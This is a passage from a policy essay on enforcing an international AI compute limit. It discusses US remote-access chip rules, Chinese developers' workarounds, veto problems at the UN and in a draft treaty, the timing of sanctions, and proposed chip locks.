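Several provisions close loopholes that arms embargoes also have.

- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't split a large customer among several small sites.
- The rule applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive.
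- It covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value.
- Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned users.

The threat to operators resembles what Biersteker and van Bergeijk call deepening a sanction. The licences for five third countries are closer to widening it, because customers in Brazil have to bear a burden meant for companies in China. The rule also applies to Chinese companies by nationality, whatever they have done. An AI agreement would need a narrower rule to punish a breach without also punishing developers who had kept to the limit.

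### What the rule did in its first weeks

The rule quickly affected rented computing. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre the week the United States announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

According to people familiar with the companies cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the US chip curbs may delay it until early 2027 or later. These are forecasts by unnamed insiders, who may have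 reason to exaggerate the damage. Part of Z.AI's expected delay is also due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

Some of the cost fell on third parties. Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. The rule is a likely cause of the fall, though probably not the only one. Nobody has measured whether the rule hurt Chinese officials. As one would expect of a measure that constrains, it may delay Chinese companies without putting personal pressure on the people who decide China's AI policy.

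### Smuggling and substitution

Companies had been getting around the earlier controls for months. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November, the company was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe, where American law did not then prevent it (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Days later, Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report.

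Chip controls can also push developers to find ways to use fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models with comparatively little computing power, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. If Kratsios is right, this was partly because Moonshot evaded the controls and distilled an American model; otherwise, the company found a way to build a strong model with less computing power. Either explanation would make chip controls look less effective. In November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

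A penalized state would also benefit as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in two years and less than 4 × 10²³ in three. A state could then train it below the agreed limit, with far fewer chips. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training as well as chips, but the research would be far harder to police. Chip curbs may speed up that research, though nobody can say by how much, since Chinese developers would want cheaper models anyway.

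American policy has also changed direction often enough to weaken the threat. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Ten months later the remote-access rule tightened the controls again. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026) that this had no precedent in the fellow's experience. A target that sees these reversals may decide to wait for the next one.

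China already faces broad chip controls without having broken any agreement, so the threat of a chip ban would have less force against it than against a country that buys chips freely. An agreement could solve this by offering monitored access to chips and withdrawing it after a breach, much as Belfield proposes. That would mean relaxing the existing controls first, and American officials who see those controls as a national security measure would probably resist.

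### The veto

The Security Council could in principle order every UN member to apply any of the four measures. But the United States and China, the states most able to breach an AI limit, could each veto sanctions on themselves or on a friendly state.

The MIRI draft has the same problem in a smaller body. As long as its Executive Council consists only of the United States and China, each can block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues get round this by letting both countries keep investigating each other with their own intelligence services, and by letting any member with credible evidence take protective actions without the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, and other members should not retaliate against those that follow the draft's rules.

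This leaves the accuser to judge the case and carry out the punishment. If the United States acted on mistaken intelligence, a Chinese data centre might be destroyed before the review began. Economic penalties are safer in this respect because governments can lift a chip ban or unfreeze an account.

An agreement could instead make penalties start automatically unless the members vote to stop them. The mechanism that restored the older UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 worked roughly like this, and no veto could block their return. But Russia and China then refused to recognize the result. Automatic penalties would avoid a veto but would still need cooperation from the states that would have used one.

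Governments could also act without the UN, as the United States did with chips. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a small group of countries could impose a meaningful ban. A ban works against a medium-sized state but would work much less well against China, which can retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, in response to American tariffs. A ban would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and whose export rules apply to data centres on other continents. China would find it hard to accept an agreement that could penalize everyone except its strongest member.

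### A model can be finished before the first sanction

In the worked example of a breach, the training run crossed the limit in under three days. The MIRI draft gives the suspected state five days to explain itself, so a run could pass the limit before the explanation was due, even if someone raised the alarm on the first day. Sanctions take even longer. About 40 percent of those that succeed do so within a year, and Moonshot normally releases two major models in that time.

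The draft allows states to skip sanctions in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a training run takes weeks, a government could describe almost any breach that way and go straight to sabotage. Drafters who want economic penalties to come first would need to make them nearly as fast by settling whom to sanction, which goods to restrict and the conditions for relief before any breach occurs. The agreement would help because its inspectors would already know which companies run large groups of chips and where, whereas the UN had to gather comparable information itself when it froze UNITA's money.

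A demand to delete a finished model would also be hard to verify, because the developer may have copied it and nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The few UN sanctions that succeeded at coercion came with demands that outsiders could check. A demand to hand over the chips and admit inspectors would therefore be better than a demand to undo the breach. It would still matter after training ends, because a state also needs many chips to run a model on a large scale.

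Scher and colleagues mention a faster measure that they left out of their draft. Manufacturers could build locks into AI chips so that they work only with regular approval from several countries, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Withholding approval would almost literally be an asset freeze, since the state would still own its chips but could not use them. It would also affect chips already inside the country, on which an ordinary freeze or export ban has little effect. The technology is not ready, however. Scher and colleagues warn that existing monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass it, and a government planning a breach would have a strong reason to look for them.
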